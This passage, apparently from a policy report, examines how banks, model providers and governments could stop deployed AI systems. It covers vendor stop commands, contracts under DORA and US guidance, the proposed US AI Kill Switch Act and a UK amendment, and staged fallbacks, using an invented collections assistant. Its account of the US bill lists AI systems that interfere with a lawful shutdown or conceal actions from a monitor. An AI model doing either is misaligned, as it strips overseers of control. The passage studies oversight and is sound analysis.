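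The vendor's software then extends the stop to the model provider by blocking new requests made on the bank's behalf and cancelling the bank's unfinished batches. If the provider completes some of those batches anyway, the vendor holds the results without acting on them. Other subcontractors that perform part of the service must also receive the command. The vendor collects their replies and attaches them to its own.

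That reply is the acknowledgement, a signed list of what stopped, when it stopped and what didn't. Software companies already offer small versions of it. Notion, which makes workplace software, lets an administrator disable an agent with a command, and the response shows both the administrator's setting and whether the agent can run. But if an agent has paused after reaching a spending limit, Notion rejects the command, gives the reason and leaves the agent unchanged. If the administrator ignores the error and a colleague later raises the limit, the agent might start working again. A bank's stop command should take effect even on an idle system.

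The table shows what an acknowledgement could contain if the invented vendor had built such a command and finished the stop in five minutes. The bank sends the command and closes its own interface at 10:00.

| Part of the service | Acknowledgement (invented) | What the bank can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plan changes | Halted at 10:01; 1,280 tasks held | Whether its interface receives further attempts |
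| Messages | Halted at 10:05; 520 sent and 1,480 held | Whether test customers receive anything |
| Scheduled jobs | Next morning's run suspended | Whether plan changes arrive the next morning |
| Model provider | New requests blocked at 10:02; 30 requests finished anyway, results held | Nothing, unless the provider reports to the bank directly |
| Copies of the customer file | Two copies found; use blocked at 10:05 | Nothing before an audit |

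A five-minute limit allows 40 messages after the command, compared with 960 over the 120 minutes. A bank can set the limit by working backwards from the number of wrong messages it could correct in a day. The limit should run until the acknowledgement arrives, because staff who don't know the system has stopped will keep trying to stop it.

If the limit passes without an acknowledgement, staff need to reach an engineer who can halt the service at any hour, because an ordinary help desk may only be able to open a ticket. The bank and the vendor should also agree that only the bank can restart the service. Otherwise an engineer who finds the assistant idle may assume it has crashed and switch it back on.

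Both firms then have to run joint drills, in which the bank sends the command while the assistant has work in its queue and measures the time until the last message leaves. The bank should hold at least one drill at night or at a weekend, and leave the stop in place past the start time of the next scheduled run. The drill should end with a restart, because accidentally releasing 1,280 old tasks would repeat the original error.

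### The contract behind the command

A vendor may treat a stop command as a request if no contract requires it to comply. Duffus and May say that older software agreements typically give the bank no right to take a system offline, so the manager the bank has named as responsible for the system has no real authority over it. In *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late*, veteran risk manager Jeannie Pumphrey calls contract terms and exit plans crucial safeguards against changes in vendors' use of AI.

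The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets binding rules for financial institutions that buy information technology services. The institution remains fully responsible for its legal obligations. Article 28 covers the management of vendors, and Article 29 covers dependence on particular vendors and their subcontractors. Article 30 lists terms that every contract must contain, and further terms for services that support a "critical or important" function. The invented bank would have to decide whether debt collection is such a function.

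US banks have guidance instead of such a list. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it jointly in June 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final guidance on third-party risk management* (2023) describes it as principles and considerations. The agencies set out contract terms that a bank "typically considers" and let the bank adjust them to the risk.

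Neither Articles 28 to 30 nor the contract section of the US guidance requires an immediate remote stop, though both cover ending a contract. Under Article 28, an institution must be able to terminate if the vendor seriously breaches the law or the contract, if monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the service, if the vendor shows weaknesses in managing technology risk, or if the supervisor can no longer supervise the institution effectively. But termination is slow, because Article 30 requires contracts to set notice periods and, for critical or important functions, a transition period in which the vendor continues to provide the service. The US agencies likewise recommend reasonable time frames for an orderly transition. Even when a bank's main federal regulator formally directs it to end a relationship, the agencies suggest that the contract let the bank do so with reasonable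 notice.

These terms make sense for the danger their drafters mainly had in mind, a vendor that fails while the bank still depends on it. In the invented example, the vendor keeps working after the bank wants it to stop. A bank therefore needs a separate right to suspend its own service at any time, for any reason, without ending the contract or paying a penalty. The contract should also state that the vendor's duty to keep the service available doesn't apply while the bank has suspended it.

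DORA allows an institution to contract for a stop that reaches into the vendor's systems, because Article 30 sets minimum terms and the parties can add to them. For critical or important functions, contracts must already contain precise performance targets, so that the institution can have failures corrected without undue delay. One of these targets could be the time between a stop command and its acknowledgement. The institution could then measure that time in each drill and claim a breach of contract if the vendor missed the target.

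Incident clauses need broader wording than either text provides. DORA requires the vendor to help with technology incidents related to its service, either free or at a price set in advance. For critical or important functions, the vendor must also report developments that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. But the hypothetical assistant could meet every target for speed and availability while writing bad payment plans, and the vendor might argue that no incident had occurred.

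The US agencies come closer to addressing this problem by suggesting that vendors notify banks of compliance lapses and other events that pose a significant risk to the bank or its customers, and promptly pass on complaints that the bank is responsible for answering. Duffus and May want a specific duty to flag complaints that suggest a problem with the AI. In the invented example, customers who don't understand a message may reply to the vendor's messaging service, so the vendor could have the first evidence of the error. The contract should define wrong decisions and unusual numbers of complaints as incidents.

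Audit rights let the bank find out before an emergency whether the stop command works. For critical or important functions, DORA gives the institution, its appointed auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The US agencies describe periodic independent audits of the vendor and its relevant subcontractors. An auditor could check that every queue, scheduler and retry program reads the marker. A general security certificate probably wouldn't show this, and the US agencies advise banks to check whether the scope of such reports is relevant to the service they are buying.

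The model provider needs equal attention. Contracts under DORA must state whether the vendor may subcontract services that support critical or important functions, and on what conditions. The institution must also assess whether long or complex chains of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the work. In the United States, the agencies note that a bank has less direct control when it has no relationship with the subcontractor, and suggest terms on notice, consent and the vendor's liability for its subcontractors. A bank that wants a stop to reach the provider would add a duty for the vendor to pass the command on, and a time limit for the provider that matches the vendor's own. If the vendor promises to stop within five minutes but the provider takes ten to cancel, the vendor can keep its promise only by holding back the results that arrive late.

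Exit terms cover the customer data that remains with the vendor after a stop. For critical or important functions, DORA requires tested exit plans that let the institution move its data from the vendor to elsewhere or in-house. The US agencies recommend terms on the timely return or destruction of data. Immediate destruction would be a mistake after an incident, because the invented bank needs the vendor's copy of the file and the held tasks to work out who received what. A suspension clause can forbid the vendor to use the data but require it to keep the data until the bank has taken a copy, after which the vendor can delete it.

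### What banks have asked for together

AFME's paper lists eight requests to vendors. The association's members want vendors to release AI features separately from other updates, disclose all generative AI in a product, and give adequate notice before adding more. They ask for a "toggle" that turns AI on and off for a user or a group. They also want vendors to disclose where they and their suppliers use AI, what they do with a bank's data, and how the model is built and trained. Finally, they ask vendors to avoid "AI washing", or exaggerating the AI in a product, because even a false claim forces the bank to carry out a risk assessment.

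The toggle is the closest of these to a kill switch, but AFME wants it mainly for introducing a product gradually. A bank could give a new feature to 20 employees first and add others later, which makes the bank less likely to reject the release. Turning the feature off for those employees might not stop a task already running on the vendor's machines. AFME does not ask vendors to halt queues, pass a stop to the model provider or acknowledge it within a set time. The paper also doesn't bind any vendor, since AFME is a trade body. But a fuller stop would start with a separate release and a separate switch, because a vendor can't halt only the AI until it has separated the AI from the rest of the product.

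### Whether a bank could get this, and trust it

A small bank may be unable to get any of these terms, because a large vendor can offer its standard contract and lose little if the bank goes elsewhere. DORA gives an EU bank some leverage over the terms it lists, since a vendor that refuses them can't properly serve EU institutions. DORA doesn't list an immediate stop, so the bank has to bargain for one.

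One reply is that banks can bargain together, which the US agencies say may give them an advantage. Building a stop command costs the vendor about the same whether one client or fifty will use it, and the platform controls from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are already standard features. The US agencies say a bank that still can't get the command should assess the remaining risk, decide whether to accept it, and consider another vendor or doing the work itself. The FSB suggests compensating controls when a vendor withholds information, and the same approach works for a missing stop. For example, if the invented bank sent its file in batches of 120 customers every 15 minutes, and waited for each batch to finish before sending the next, a vendor that ignored every call could send at most 120 more messages, assuming one per customer.

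Shared systems make a vendor-side stop technically difficult. The invented vendor may hold tasks for forty banks in one queue and send all their requests to the model provider through one account. It can't let one bank switch off equipment that the other thirty-nine need. DORA addresses this problem for audits by letting the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights.

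The stop command avoids most of the difficulty because it acts on one bank's tasks and leaves the machines running. Each task must carry a label showing which bank it belongs to, which the vendor probably needs anyway to keep one bank's customers separate from another's. If the model provider can't tell the banks apart, the vendor can still block the bank's requests before they leave and hold any late answers when they return. This approach fails if the software mixes several clients' work in a single task, and a bank should ask about that before it signs the contract. The command also does little for the other thirty-nine banks if the fault is in the shared model, since each has to notice the problem and send its own command.

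Verification is the hardest of the three problems. A digital signature proves that the vendor issued the acknowledgement and that nobody altered it afterwards, but the acknowledgement may still be wrong. An honest mistake is more likely than a lie. For example, the vendor's engineers may have forgotten an old messaging queue when they built the command, and the software would then report that every queue the command covers has stopped.

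The bank can first check that the totals in the acknowledgement match the file. In the invented acknowledgement, 520 messages sent and 1,480 held add up to the 2,000 customers in the file, and a shortfall would reveal a missing queue. The bank can also test from outside the vendor's systems whether messages have stopped, for example by making every hundredth entry in the file a test customer whose phone is at the bank. At 8 messages a minute, a queue still running in order would reach one of those phones within 12 and a half minutes. If no message arrives in that time, that is good evidence against the failure in the example, where the whole service kept running for two hours.

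The test phones are much less likely to reveal a small leak than a large one. After the stop at 10:05, 15 of the 1,480 held messages belong to test customers. If a forgotten program sent ten of the 1,480 at random, the chance that at least one reached a test phone would be only about 10 percent. The bank would do better if the messages went out through its own account with the telephone company, because it could then count every message without asking the vendor.

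No outside test can prove that a copy of the file is no longer in use, and an audit months later will show only what the vendor recorded and kept. The bank has to rely on the vendor's word and the penalties in the contract for that part of the stop.

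## The case for a stop held by the provider, the market or the state

The main argument for giving a stop switch to the model provider, a stock exchange or the government is that each can act for every institution at once, whereas a stop command from one bank leaves the assistants at the vendor's other clients running. Suppose that the vendor in the invented example serves forty banks of the same size, and that a faulty update from the model provider makes every new payment plan wrong from 9:00. By 10:00 each bank's assistant has made 720 wrong plan changes, for a total of 28,800. One bank notices and orders a stop. If the other thirty-nine need another hour to find the fault, their assistants make 28,080 more wrong changes, all of which the model provider could prevent by withdrawing the update at 10:00.

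The first bank sees only its own customers and may spend part of the hour checking whether its morning file was at fault. It probably doesn't know who the vendor's other clients are. Stopping alone is also expensive, because the bank has to find staff to do the work while its competitors keep their systems running. It costs even more in a falling market, because a firm that switches off its selling program while others keep selling keeps shares that are losing value. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for another to stop first, and a halt that applies to everyone removes that reason.

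The provider has reason to hesitate, because a single complaint may be a mistake and a general stop takes a working product away from any client the fault doesn't affect. But in the invented example, every ten minutes spent checking allows up to 4,680 more wrong plans at the other thirty-nine banks. The provider also loses income whenever it stops the product, which is an argument for letting a public authority give the order.

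### Breeden's argument about agents that respond alike

In *Agents of change*, a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) described a failure that could happen without any firm making a mistake. If AI agents respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers, she said, they could amplify volatility when markets are under stress, especially if their objectives have drifted. For example, trading agents that use the same model might all respond to a falling price by selling. Their sales would push the price lower and prompt them to sell again.

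A firm that checked its own agent might find nothing wrong, because the agent could be within its limits and following its instructions when it sells into a falling market. If the firm stopped it anyway, the other agents would go on selling. Breeden concluded that the question had broadened from whether firms can use models well to whether the financial system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes.

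Breeden raised market-wide stops as a subject for research. She said simulations could help explore whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, whether the agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". Seers (2026) reported the same day that the Bank of England was considering such measures. That is accurate if it means the Bank is studying whether to have them, but Breeden did not propose a trigger or a date.

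A circuit breaker is a rule that requires an exchange to pause trading when prices move too far. It applies to every order, so the exchange doesn't have to work out which orders came from AI agents or which model those agents use. A switch that stopped only faulty AI would need that information. Investment firms in the EU must already be able to trace each order to an algorithm, but an exchange can't tell from the algorithm's name whose model it uses. However, a general pause also blocks investors whose purchases might have steadied the price. An exchange can halt only what passes through it, so a trading halt wouldn't affect the invented bank's payment plans.

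### What the simulations could settle

The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April that it was testing for this kind of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank rejected the committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

The simulation work that Breeden mentioned is a joint project of the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents that run on large language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial financial market. BIS plans to compare them with agents that follow simple fixed rules, to identify what makes agents act alike and whether they amplify a shock. The researchers will also test interventions. The comparison matters because fixed-rule programs can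 also all sell at once, so a crash among the language-model agents wouldn't by itself show that AI had made matters worse.

The cause of any herding would also affect who should hold the stop. If agents sell together because they share a model, the model provider could stop the herding by withdrawing the model or restoring an earlier version. If they sell together because their owners gave them similar instructions or because they read the same news, withdrawing one model would achieve little and a trading halt would work better. An experiment can separate these causes by changing one at a time, which nobody can do in a real market.

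BIS listed Logos as ongoing on 4 June 2026, with a proof-of-concept report planned. Herding by AI agents is a plausible danger, but the project has not yet measured it. Breeden herself said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, although this could change quickly. The hypothetical case of forty banks needs fewer assumptions, because one bad update to a shared product is enough to cause it.

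### Two proposals for a government switch

Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed powers that would let a minister order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed "last-resort powers" in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

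| | US bill | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of State, once regulations confer the power |
| Who must obey | Companies that offer a covered AI system to others and, with their affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from it | Data-centre operators, and companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale |
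| What the order can require | Proportionate action, from suspending one account to shutting the system down | Shutdown of a data centre or an AI system |
| What must happen first | The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred | The Secretary of State reasonably believes that AI has contributed to a breach or failure of important computer systems that poses a catastrophic risk |
| How the company can object | It can petition the Secretary within 48 hours, which doesn't suspend the order, and a federal appeals court within 60 days | It can ask the High Court to cancel or change enforcement measures, or to order compensation |
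| Maximum penalty | $20 million for each day of disobeying an order | Two years in prison for failing to meet the duties to prepare |

The US bill would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. The Secretary would update the definitions every year. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend an account or "use pattern", and shut the system down. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, confirm that it had complied, and submit to a government check.

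The bill's definition of an incident suits a runaway system better than a bad product. It includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The invented bank's faulty payment plans would do far less harm than that. Other kinds of incident have no damage threshold: interfering with a lawful shutdown, concealing actions from a monitoring system, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. On a broad reading, that last category could include an assistant that ignored a bank's instructions. Breeden's herd of trading agents fits less easily, because each agent may be doing what its owner intended. The Secretary would have to argue that the crash they caused together was unintended conduct by the model.

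An order under the bill would probably reach the invented bank indirectly. The vendor may be too small for the bill to cover. The order would then go to the model provider, which has no contract with the bank.

The bill remains a proposal. The official record of the U.S. Congress lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Ted Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass it before the end of the year, as his office reported in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

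The British proposal began in the House of Commons as an amendment that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted with the campaign group ControlAI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let the Secretary of State shut down data centres and the AI systems they deploy, but it required only data-centre operators to prepare for a shutdown. Clement-Jones extended those duties to the companies that deploy the AI. Operators and deployers would both have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, give the government a secure channel for sending it, and hold regular emergency exercises.

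The government rejected the idea in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). On 19 October it proposed an amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats. Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion article written after MPs debated the bill in November, explains that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. That would help investigators after an incident but wouldn't halt any system. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control,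 Burnham warns* still described the bill as "upcoming".

### Whether closing a data centre would stop the model

A government might close a building and still fail to stop the software. As A-Team Insight pointed out, a service that runs in several regions can move its traffic away from a closed site, while unrelated services in the same building fail. If a minister closed one data centre in the invented example, the model provider's software might send the vendor's requests to another country within seconds, and the assistant would carry on as before. But the bank might lose the records it needed to correct the plans if it kept them at the closed site.

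Defenders of a state power can reply that the order should go to the company rather than the data centre. A provider can refuse requests for a faulty model wherever its machines are, just as it can close a customer's account. Both proposals allow for such an order. The US bill gives power only over companies and their AI systems, while the UK amendment covers AI systems as well as data centres. In Britain, closing a data centre could then be a last resort if the provider can't or won't obey.

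An order can also be narrow. The US bill requires companies to be able to suspend one pattern of use, so the Secretary could in principle stop lenders from using a model while hospitals continue to use it. But the provider would have to be able to tell lenders from hospitals, and it may see only the account of a vendor that serves many kinds of client. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the emergency power itself requires only that the action be proportionate.

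Neither reply applies to a model that anyone can download. Breeden said that open-source models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones and that people can breach their safeguards. If an institution runs such a model on its own machines, the developer can't switch it off. Dangerous models could also remain in use abroad, as the British government argued.

That argument is strong when the users are criminals or hostile states, who would use the model from elsewhere. It is much weaker for a faulty model in ordinary banking, because regulated institutions would generally obey an order and have no reason to use the faulty model from another country. Their supervisor could therefore tell them directly to stop using it, without needing power over data centres. The supervisor would first have to know which institutions depended on the model, including those that had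 bought it inside another company's product.

British authorities have some of the regulatory framework for this. The Treasury can designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms, and it recently named five more, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The Bank of England and two other regulators jointly oversee the services these suppliers provide to the financial sector. But the regime covers only specific services of systemic importance, so a mid-sized collections vendor might fall outside it even if forty banks used its product.

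### When the institution is on the receiving end

A switch that can stop a faulty model for every bank can also stop a working one. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, said in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain's reliance on foreign technology gives other governments and companies an effective kill switch over the country's infrastructure. ITPro also cites a survey by the technology company Proton in which 74 percent of respondents worried about losing access to services. Boost sells a domestic alternative, and the survey measures worry, not how often people have lost access. Still, the dependence is real, because a US order to an American provider could halt a British bank's assistant.

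The two legislative proposals offer customers little warning. Under the US bill, the provider must tell users about an order "to the extent practicable", but only after the Secretary has issued it. Only the provider can ask the Secretary to reconsider. The UK amendment would require the minister to explain an order to Parliament within seven days, but it contains no requirement to notify the institutions that use the system. The provider would also have to complete a review and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting the system, so institutions could be without it even after the emergency ends.

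Suppose the model in the invented example is working properly and an outside order disables it without warning at 10:00. As with any halt an hour into the run, at least 240 customers have new terms that nobody has explained to them, and 1,280 more are still waiting for a plan. The bank's interface is open and its data is intact, but the vendor's software can no longer choose plans or write messages. If the bank had prepared a standard letter that takes its figures from the account records, it could inform the first group without a model, though it would need the vendor's list of sent messages to identify them. The other 1,280 would go to whatever fallback the bank had ready.

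A commercial decision may come with more notice. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor, which makes software that helps programmers write code. It proposed a shut-off date of 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI was responding to a change in Cursor's ownership, so a company that used the models through Cursor could not have foreseen the decision by monitoring them, however closely.

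A bank in that position could have spent the 76 days finding out which teams relied on OpenAI's models through Cursor, then testing another model or arranging access through a different product. Even 76 days would have been tight for banks with a slow approval process. If the invented bank needed 12 weeks to test a replacement for its collections assistant, it would miss the deadline by 8 days even if it began on the day of the announcement. If the vendor took two weeks to pass on the news, the bank would miss it by 22 days.

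The bank can reduce that delay if its contract requires the vendor to forward any notice from the model provider within a day or two. The contract could also require the vendor to disclose a planned sale of the company. The bank can also ask which provider's model each product uses. Otherwise it may learn only later that its collections assistant and customer chatbot, bought from different vendors, rely on the same model.

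A second provider helps only if it is independent of the first. Two models on the same cloud host could both become unavailable if the government closed that host's data centres. If forty banks have chosen the same substitute, they may overload it when they need it. Breeden asked whether banks should be able to take over one another's basic functions after a cyber attack, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022. That arrangement would fail in a model shutdown if the rescuing bank had lost the same model.

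## The case for staged limits and fallbacks over a single switch

Customers keep falling behind on their payments whether the bank or an outside authority stops the model. The bank therefore needs a fallback to take over when the model stops, such as staff, fixed rules or an earlier model. Advocates of staged limits argue that a full stop without a fallback can itself harm customers. They also want the bank to have milder measures it can use early, while it is still unsure what has gone wrong.

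### Meghji and Chabria on the single switch

Sultan Meghji, who runs the technology consulting firm Frontier Foundry and was chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, thinks every bank should have a kill switch but regards it as a bare minimum. He cares more about whether the bank would know when to use it. He argues that most institutions have no "tripwires" that define abnormal behaviour, so nobody would use the switch until the damage was done.

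He also calls the switch itself a risk, because a bank that cuts off an AI system in the middle of payments, fraud screening or collections, with nothing to replace it, causes a second incident. He proposes first throttling the system, then constraining it, then putting a person in the loop, and only then stopping it. He wants bank boards to ask how staff would learn today, rather than in a quarterly review, that a system was behaving abnormally, and what would happen in the first hour afterwards.

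Meghji's worst case is a model that drifts for months, and a fast switch barely helps in that case. Suppose 2 percent of the invented assistant's new plans are slightly too expensive. That is 40 customers a day, or 2,400 after 60 working days if each day's file contains different people. At that point, stopping the plan changes instantly rather than after half an hour would prevent about 7 more wrong plans.

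Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive who heads the consultancy Thoughtlinks, told American Banker that a bank needs a rehearsed plan that names who can order a stop, sets the trigger and the fallback, and assigns someone to inform customers and the regulator. "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control," he said. He considers the switch a last line of defence, behind controls that check each of the AI's actions before it takes effect.

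The fallback also determines whether anyone will order a shutdown. Duffus and May point out that if managers won't disable a failing system because essential work would stop with it, the kill switch "exists only on paper". They want one named person to have the authority to order it, because a committee tends to stall when speed matters most.

### What the surveys measured

Meghji and Chabria both sell advice to companies, so their impressions of what most banks lack need checking against other evidence. The best-known figure, American Banker's headline that 72 percent of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting, misstates a result from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). This is the same survey of 230 US bankers that ranked collections as the riskiest function for customers.

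Wolters Kluwer asked bankers which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. Kill-switch protocols were chosen by 34 percent, reporting AI failures to regulators by 38 percent, and either putting things right for customers or preparing for attacks by the other 28 percent. The headline adds the first two figures together, but a banker who chose reporting may work at a bank with an excellent kill switch.

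The survey shows that many bankers consider stopping a model a relative weakness, but the 34 percent isn't a count of banks without a switch. Everyone had to name a weakest area, so a banker whose institution had a well-tested switch would still choose stopping a model if the other three areas were stronger, and a banker with no switch might choose reporting because it was in a worse state. The respondents were also individuals, and several could work for the same bank.

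The research company FT Longitude, with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, later surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 42 percent lacked defined kill switches for models that cross preset boundaries, and only 19 percent monitored drift in real time. If the other 58 percent have such switches, about three times as many banks can stop a model as can see it drifting in real time. That supports Meghji's argument, though SAS and Microsoft have products to sell and the banks assessed themselves.

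### Where the damage comes from

The harm from a sudden fault depends on how fast the system acts and how long it keeps acting. For each channel, the calculation is:

harm = actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to take effect)

Suppose the invented assistant starts making wrong plans at 9:00. Staff notice after 15 minutes, and a manager takes another 10 to order a stop. The bank's interface closes 5 minutes later, so plan changes continue for 30 minutes at 12 a minute, which makes 360. The vendor needs 120 minutes from the order to halt the messages, so they continue for 145 minutes at 8 a minute, which makes 1,160. The total is 1,520 actions.

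These are counts of actions rather than people, since most customers with a wrong plan also get a message. If the vendor sends one message to each customer in file order, the fault reaches 1,160 people. About 800 of them read about a plan change that the bank blocked by closing its interface.

| Invented example | Plan changes | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 360 | 1,160 | 1,520 |
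| Bank detects the fault in 7.5 minutes | 270 | 1,100 | 1,370 |
| Manager decides at once | 240 | 1,080 | 1,320 |
| Vendor halts messages in 15 minutes | 360 | 320 | 680 |
| Access token delays the bank's own stop by 60 minutes | 1,020 | 1,160 | 2,180 |
| Bank sends 120 customers every 15 minutes | 240 | 240 | 480 |

Halving the detection time prevents 150 actions, while a vendor that stops in 15 minutes prevents 840. For a sudden fault, the bank would therefore focus on the wrong delay if it followed Meghji's emphasis on detection. The vendor's part of this stop is the slowest, and better alarms don't shorten it. A token that stays valid for an hour is nearly as bad, because it allows 660 more plan changes after the manager has made the right decision.

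The last row is the strongest case for the staged approach. It uses the same small batches that would limit the damage if the vendor did not respond. If the fault begins with the first batch, the bank has sent only two batches when the manager gives the order at 9:25, and the vendor finishes them by 9:30. The bank has therefore limited the damage before anyone knows there is a fault. Batching also adds very little delay, since the assistant needs 250 minutes to send 2,000 messages whether the file arrives whole or in parts.

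### The five stages

A bank can tighten such a limit when something looks wrong. Meghji lists four steps, and before the full stop a bank can add another in which the system keeps running but its outputs don't take effect. The June draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) also described a graded response. An institution could add controls, restrict a model's use, repair it or retire it when the model became riskier than the institution was willing to accept.

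The table sets out a plan for the invented bank, assuming it already sends its file in batches of 120. The thresholds are also invented, and a real bank would set its own from its records.

| Stage | Trigger | Who decides | Fallback | Restart test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the system to 30 customers a batch | The average new instalment differs from last month's by more than 10 percent | The batch program, which alerts the shift supervisor | Staff call customers whose payments fall due within two days | Staff check 150 recent plans and find no errors |
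| Narrow its powers: it may change an instalment by no more than 10 percent | Staff find errors only among large changes | The shift supervisor | Staff handle the larger changes | The corrected system handles 150 old cases properly |
| Require human approval of every plan | Staff find errors they can't explain | The head of collections | Four employees review each batch, and other customers keep their existing terms | Reviewers find no errors in 150 plans, and catch the errors that managers planted |
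| Run it without effect | Reviewers reject more than one plan in 20 | The head of collections | Staff set the plans, using fixed rules for simple cases | The assistant's proposals match staff decisions for a week |
| Stop it fully | Signs of an intrusion, actions that bypass the gateway, or messages the bank can't hold back | Any supervisor on duty | Existing plans stay in force, and staff take urgent cases | The head of collections and the head of risk both approve, and the system returns through the earlier stages |

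Slowing the system comes first because it does little harm if the alarm is false and makes the later stages possible. An employee who takes two minutes to check a plan can check 7 or 8 in a quarter of an hour, so four employees can keep up with batches of 30 but would need twelve more colleagues to keep up with batches of 120. At the slower pace, the assistant reaches only 960 of the 2,000 customers in an eight-hour day, so the bank has to put those with the most urgent payments first.

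Narrowing the system's powers works when staff can tell which actions are wrong. The bank's gateway can refuse any instalment outside the permitted range while letting smaller changes through. If staff misjudge which changes are safe, the fault continues while everyone believes it is under control.

Human approval is suitable when staff can recognise a fault but can't yet explain it. India's central bank expects this kind of check even in normal operation. Its final guidance calls for human oversight and verification of outputs when AI can act on its own, according to Kumari (2026) in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*.

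Running the system without letting its plans take effect allows the bank to study the fault and test a repair on real cases. If a vendor hosts the system, the bank can't do this alone. The bank's gateway can record and refuse each proposed plan, but the vendor's messaging service might still tell customers about it. The vendor has to switch off outgoing messages for the bank or run the assistant on a copy of the file with the contact details removed. Without that help, the bank should skip this stage. The approval stage has a similar weakness, because the vendor has to hold each message until an employee accepts the plan.

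The lowest rank in the plan should be able to order a full stop, but only the highest should be able to reverse it. A supervisor who must find a director first will lose minutes. The bank should tell supervisors in writing that it won't punish them for a stop that proves unnecessary, and the plan should give a name, a deputy and a telephone number for each role on each shift. Restarting is less urgent, and the people under most pressure to restart are often those whose targets suffer while the system is down, so the head of risk must agree to it.

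The restart tests use a sample of 150 plans because a smaller one could easily miss a fault. If 2 percent of plans are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 36 percent chance of containing no wrong plans, so a clean result is weak evidence that the fault is fixed. With 150 plans, that chance falls to about 5 percent. Detecting a rarer fault takes a larger sample, and the bank should keep checking plans after the restart.

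### Fraud screening and drafting need different fallbacks

A bank needs little preparation to switch off a tool that drafts letters. The staff who would have edited the drafts write the letters themselves or use last year's templates. Letters go out later than usual, but a person sends each one.

Payments keep arriving when fraud screening stops, and the bank must handle each one within seconds. If it lets them all through, criminals can take money that the bank may never recover, but if it blocks them all, wages and rent don't arrive. Indusface's *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control* similarly argues that disabling a faulty fraud model spares legitimate customers from being blocked but removes a live defence. Indusface, a security company that sells such controls, suggests a previous model, fixed rules or human review as substitutes.

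Staff can't review all of a large bank's payments themselves, so the fallback has to be automatic and able to take over the full volume immediately. It could be a rule that holds large payments to new recipients, with staff reviewing only those. The bank should run the fallback alongside the model every day, so that switching over only means acting on the fallback's results instead of the model's.

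An older model stops being a safe substitute as criminals change their methods. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 37 percent of respondents named fraud models as the detection systems most exposed to drift, false positives or governance problems, ahead of money-laundering and network monitoring. A bank that keeps an older model for emergencies should therefore test it regularly against current fraud.

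An incident at PayPal in August 2025 gives some idea of what happens when payment screening fails. The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud* (2025) cites a report in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that PayPal's scam filter had largely or entirely failed. Banks noticed millions of suspicious direct debits and blocked PayPal payments. The newspaper put the total above €10 billion without naming its sources. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* reports that a banking source gave Reuters a range from hundreds of millions to billions, and that PayPal described a temporary interruption that it had resolved.

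The banks' response protected their customers but delayed money owed to online merchants, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*. By PayPal's account, the incident was an interruption, not a deliberate stop, so it is only an analogy for a kill switch. Still, a bank that turned off its own fraud model without a working substitute would face the same choice between accepting suspicious payments and refusing good ones.

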